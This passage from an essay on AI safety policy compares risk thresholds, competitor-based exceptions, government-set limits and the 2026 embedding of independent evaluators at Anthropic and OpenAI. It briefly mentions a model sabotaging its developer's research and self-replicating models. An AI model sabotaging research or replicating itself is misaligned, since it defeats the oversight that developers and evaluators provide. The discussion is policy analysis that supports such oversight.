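This defence is strongest when several companies sell models that an attacker could use interchangeably. It is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because no rival offers the same help. It also fits misuse better than misalignment, because a competitor's carelessness does not reduce the harm if a company's own model sabotages its research. Google DeepMind's rules partly reflect this difference. They list rival models as a reason to accept the remaining risk from misuse, but not from automated AI research. For security, however, they allow comparison with rival models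 in both cases.

It also matters whether the rival's model can be withdrawn. A company can restrict a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. If A relaxed its safeguards because of a model that B later fixed, A ought to tighten them again. None of the three clauses explicitly requires this.

### A common limit on risk

One proposal is to agree on how much risk is acceptable and let companies work out which abilities would create more than that. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. These limits would use the same units for every danger, such as expected deaths or dollars, so it would be easier to notice when one domain had a much looser limit than another. A company that set its limit in advance would also find it harder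 to decide, once a model was ready to sell, that the model's risk was acceptable after all.

Other industries often use two limits on risk. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. For AI, this approach could require more of companies that can easily reduce risk further, without forcing every developer to use the same safeguards.

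The estimates are still unreliable and easy to bias. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of a biological attack to a separate assessor, so that no single person can steer the overall result. This would reduce bias, but the errors could still multiply. If five assessors each gave half the correct probability for their stage, the combined estimate would be 1/32 of the correct figure.

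A shared limit would also have to specify whether it applied to each company or to the industry. If 20 developers each posed an independent 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the combined yearly risk would be about 2%. Each could stay within its own limit while the public faced a total risk that nobody had accepted.

Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions, but not to determine them automatically. If a model crossed a limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside assessors. Companies could then use risk estimates before they were good enough to base release decisions on.

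### Drawing the line early

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations*, a paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, addresses uncertainty by proposing thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and low enough to leave a margin for error. It generally recommends setting them where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes severe. For a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, it suggests a limit as low as halfway to the level of a human expert.

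They also argue that some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, because users can often bypass safeguards or train them away. Such thresholds would remove much of the disagreement over whether a company's filters make a model safe enough. They could also prevent useful releases, since a model available only to vetted scientists would face the same limit as one that anybody could download.

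A model would reach the proposed threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it were "substantially more useful" than sources such as the scientific literature for planning and carrying out an attack. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 suggests that current models may have already crossed it. A threshold this low would not necessarily stop development, since under the proposal crossing one may instead call for stronger risk management. But developers would have to agree on that response, and the proposal defines "substantial" only as greater than "detectable", which does little to settle the argument over "meaningful" and "significant".

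The list of risks would also be hard to agree on. It includes discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyber attacks. Most of these harms build up over time, which makes them a poor fit for capability thresholds.

### Should governments set the thresholds?

The main argument for letting governments set the thresholds is that a company should not be the only judge of how much risk other people must bear. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* cites a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Governments have intelligence about who might carry out an attack, while companies know more about what their models can do, so neither has all the information needed to set a good threshold.

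A binding threshold would also deal with the problem in the two-company example, because A would know that B had to tighten its safeguards too. Anthropic has given up its own unconditional promise, but says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their standards so that developers do not gain from moving to the weakest regime, and it wants to spare smaller companies unnecessary work.

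Countries would find it hard to agree for reasons beyond competition. For example, damage that a rich country could repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France. The laws that followed in the EU and California still leave developers to choose their own capability levels.

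Regulators would also need enough expertise to check what companies report, because collecting the reports alone would add little beyond a deadline. They might have to produce their own risk estimates.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the meantime, the companies have turned to outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Open questions remained about how to pay the evaluators, how much they could see and whom they would report to.

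The first major dispute was over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications. Anthropic kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval of whole reports.

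There were also doubts about evaluators' independence. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. CNBC reports that two of three employees dismissed by OpenAI in October said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

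The arrangements that followed were better than the early negotiations suggested. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR researchers would have access similar to that of its own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

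OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms of Apollo's work, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are more limited than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools; excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, plus discussions with researchers |
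| Publication | METR's own assessments of risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What staff say | Employees may share information much as they would with a colleague | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

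Both evaluators may explain how redactions affected their reports. Otherwise, a company could hide the evidence for a finding and leave readers to assume there was none. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi thinks that may be true and praises the choice of evaluators, but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

These arrangements could eventually make thresholds easier to compare. METR now works with both companies, so it could check whether they try equally hard to draw out a model's abilities and treat doubtful results the same way. But OpenAI's initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, not on whether a model is High or Critical. Reuters also reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets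 but prevent any one person from comparing the evidence directly.

Evaluators cannot solve the competition problem, because they can publish a warning but cannot make a company delay a model. The companies also chose the evaluators and can end these voluntary arrangements. Infobae reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, while METR's main power is to publish.

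### The case for waiting

Setting common thresholds too early could lock in mistakes. Anthropic dropped its preset tests partly because they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. It also withdrew its first threshold for self-replicating models, which it considered too low. Anthropic could correct these problems by revising its own policy, but under a common standard it would have had to persuade its competitors or a government first.

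The novice trial shows that experts can misjudge how many novices will succeed and which steps they will find hard. A separate group of specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, but fewer than 7% of each group did. The researchers also expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. A common test based on these expectations would have focused on the wrong step.

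Different approaches also protect against shared mistakes. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for manipulation. If developers had agreed on a single list that year, a majority might have left manipulation out for everyone. A common list of tests would also give every company the same targets to train for, which would make good scores weaker evidence of how a model behaves outside the tests.

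These are good reasons not to fix detailed tests and safeguards, but they do not justify leaving everything to each company. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on risk can stay the same while companies replace their safeguards with better ones. A figure for severe harm also stays valid when a new model appears. Waiting is also risky, because under the present clauses a careless developer can give the others a reason to lower their standards.

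Developers could start by reporting the same details about their tests: how many attempts a model had, which tools it used, how long staff spent drawing out its abilities, what they compared it with and how they treated an unclear result. They could do this without agreeing on where the threshold should be, and it would let outsiders see whether two companies had reached different verdicts because of their models or because of their methods.
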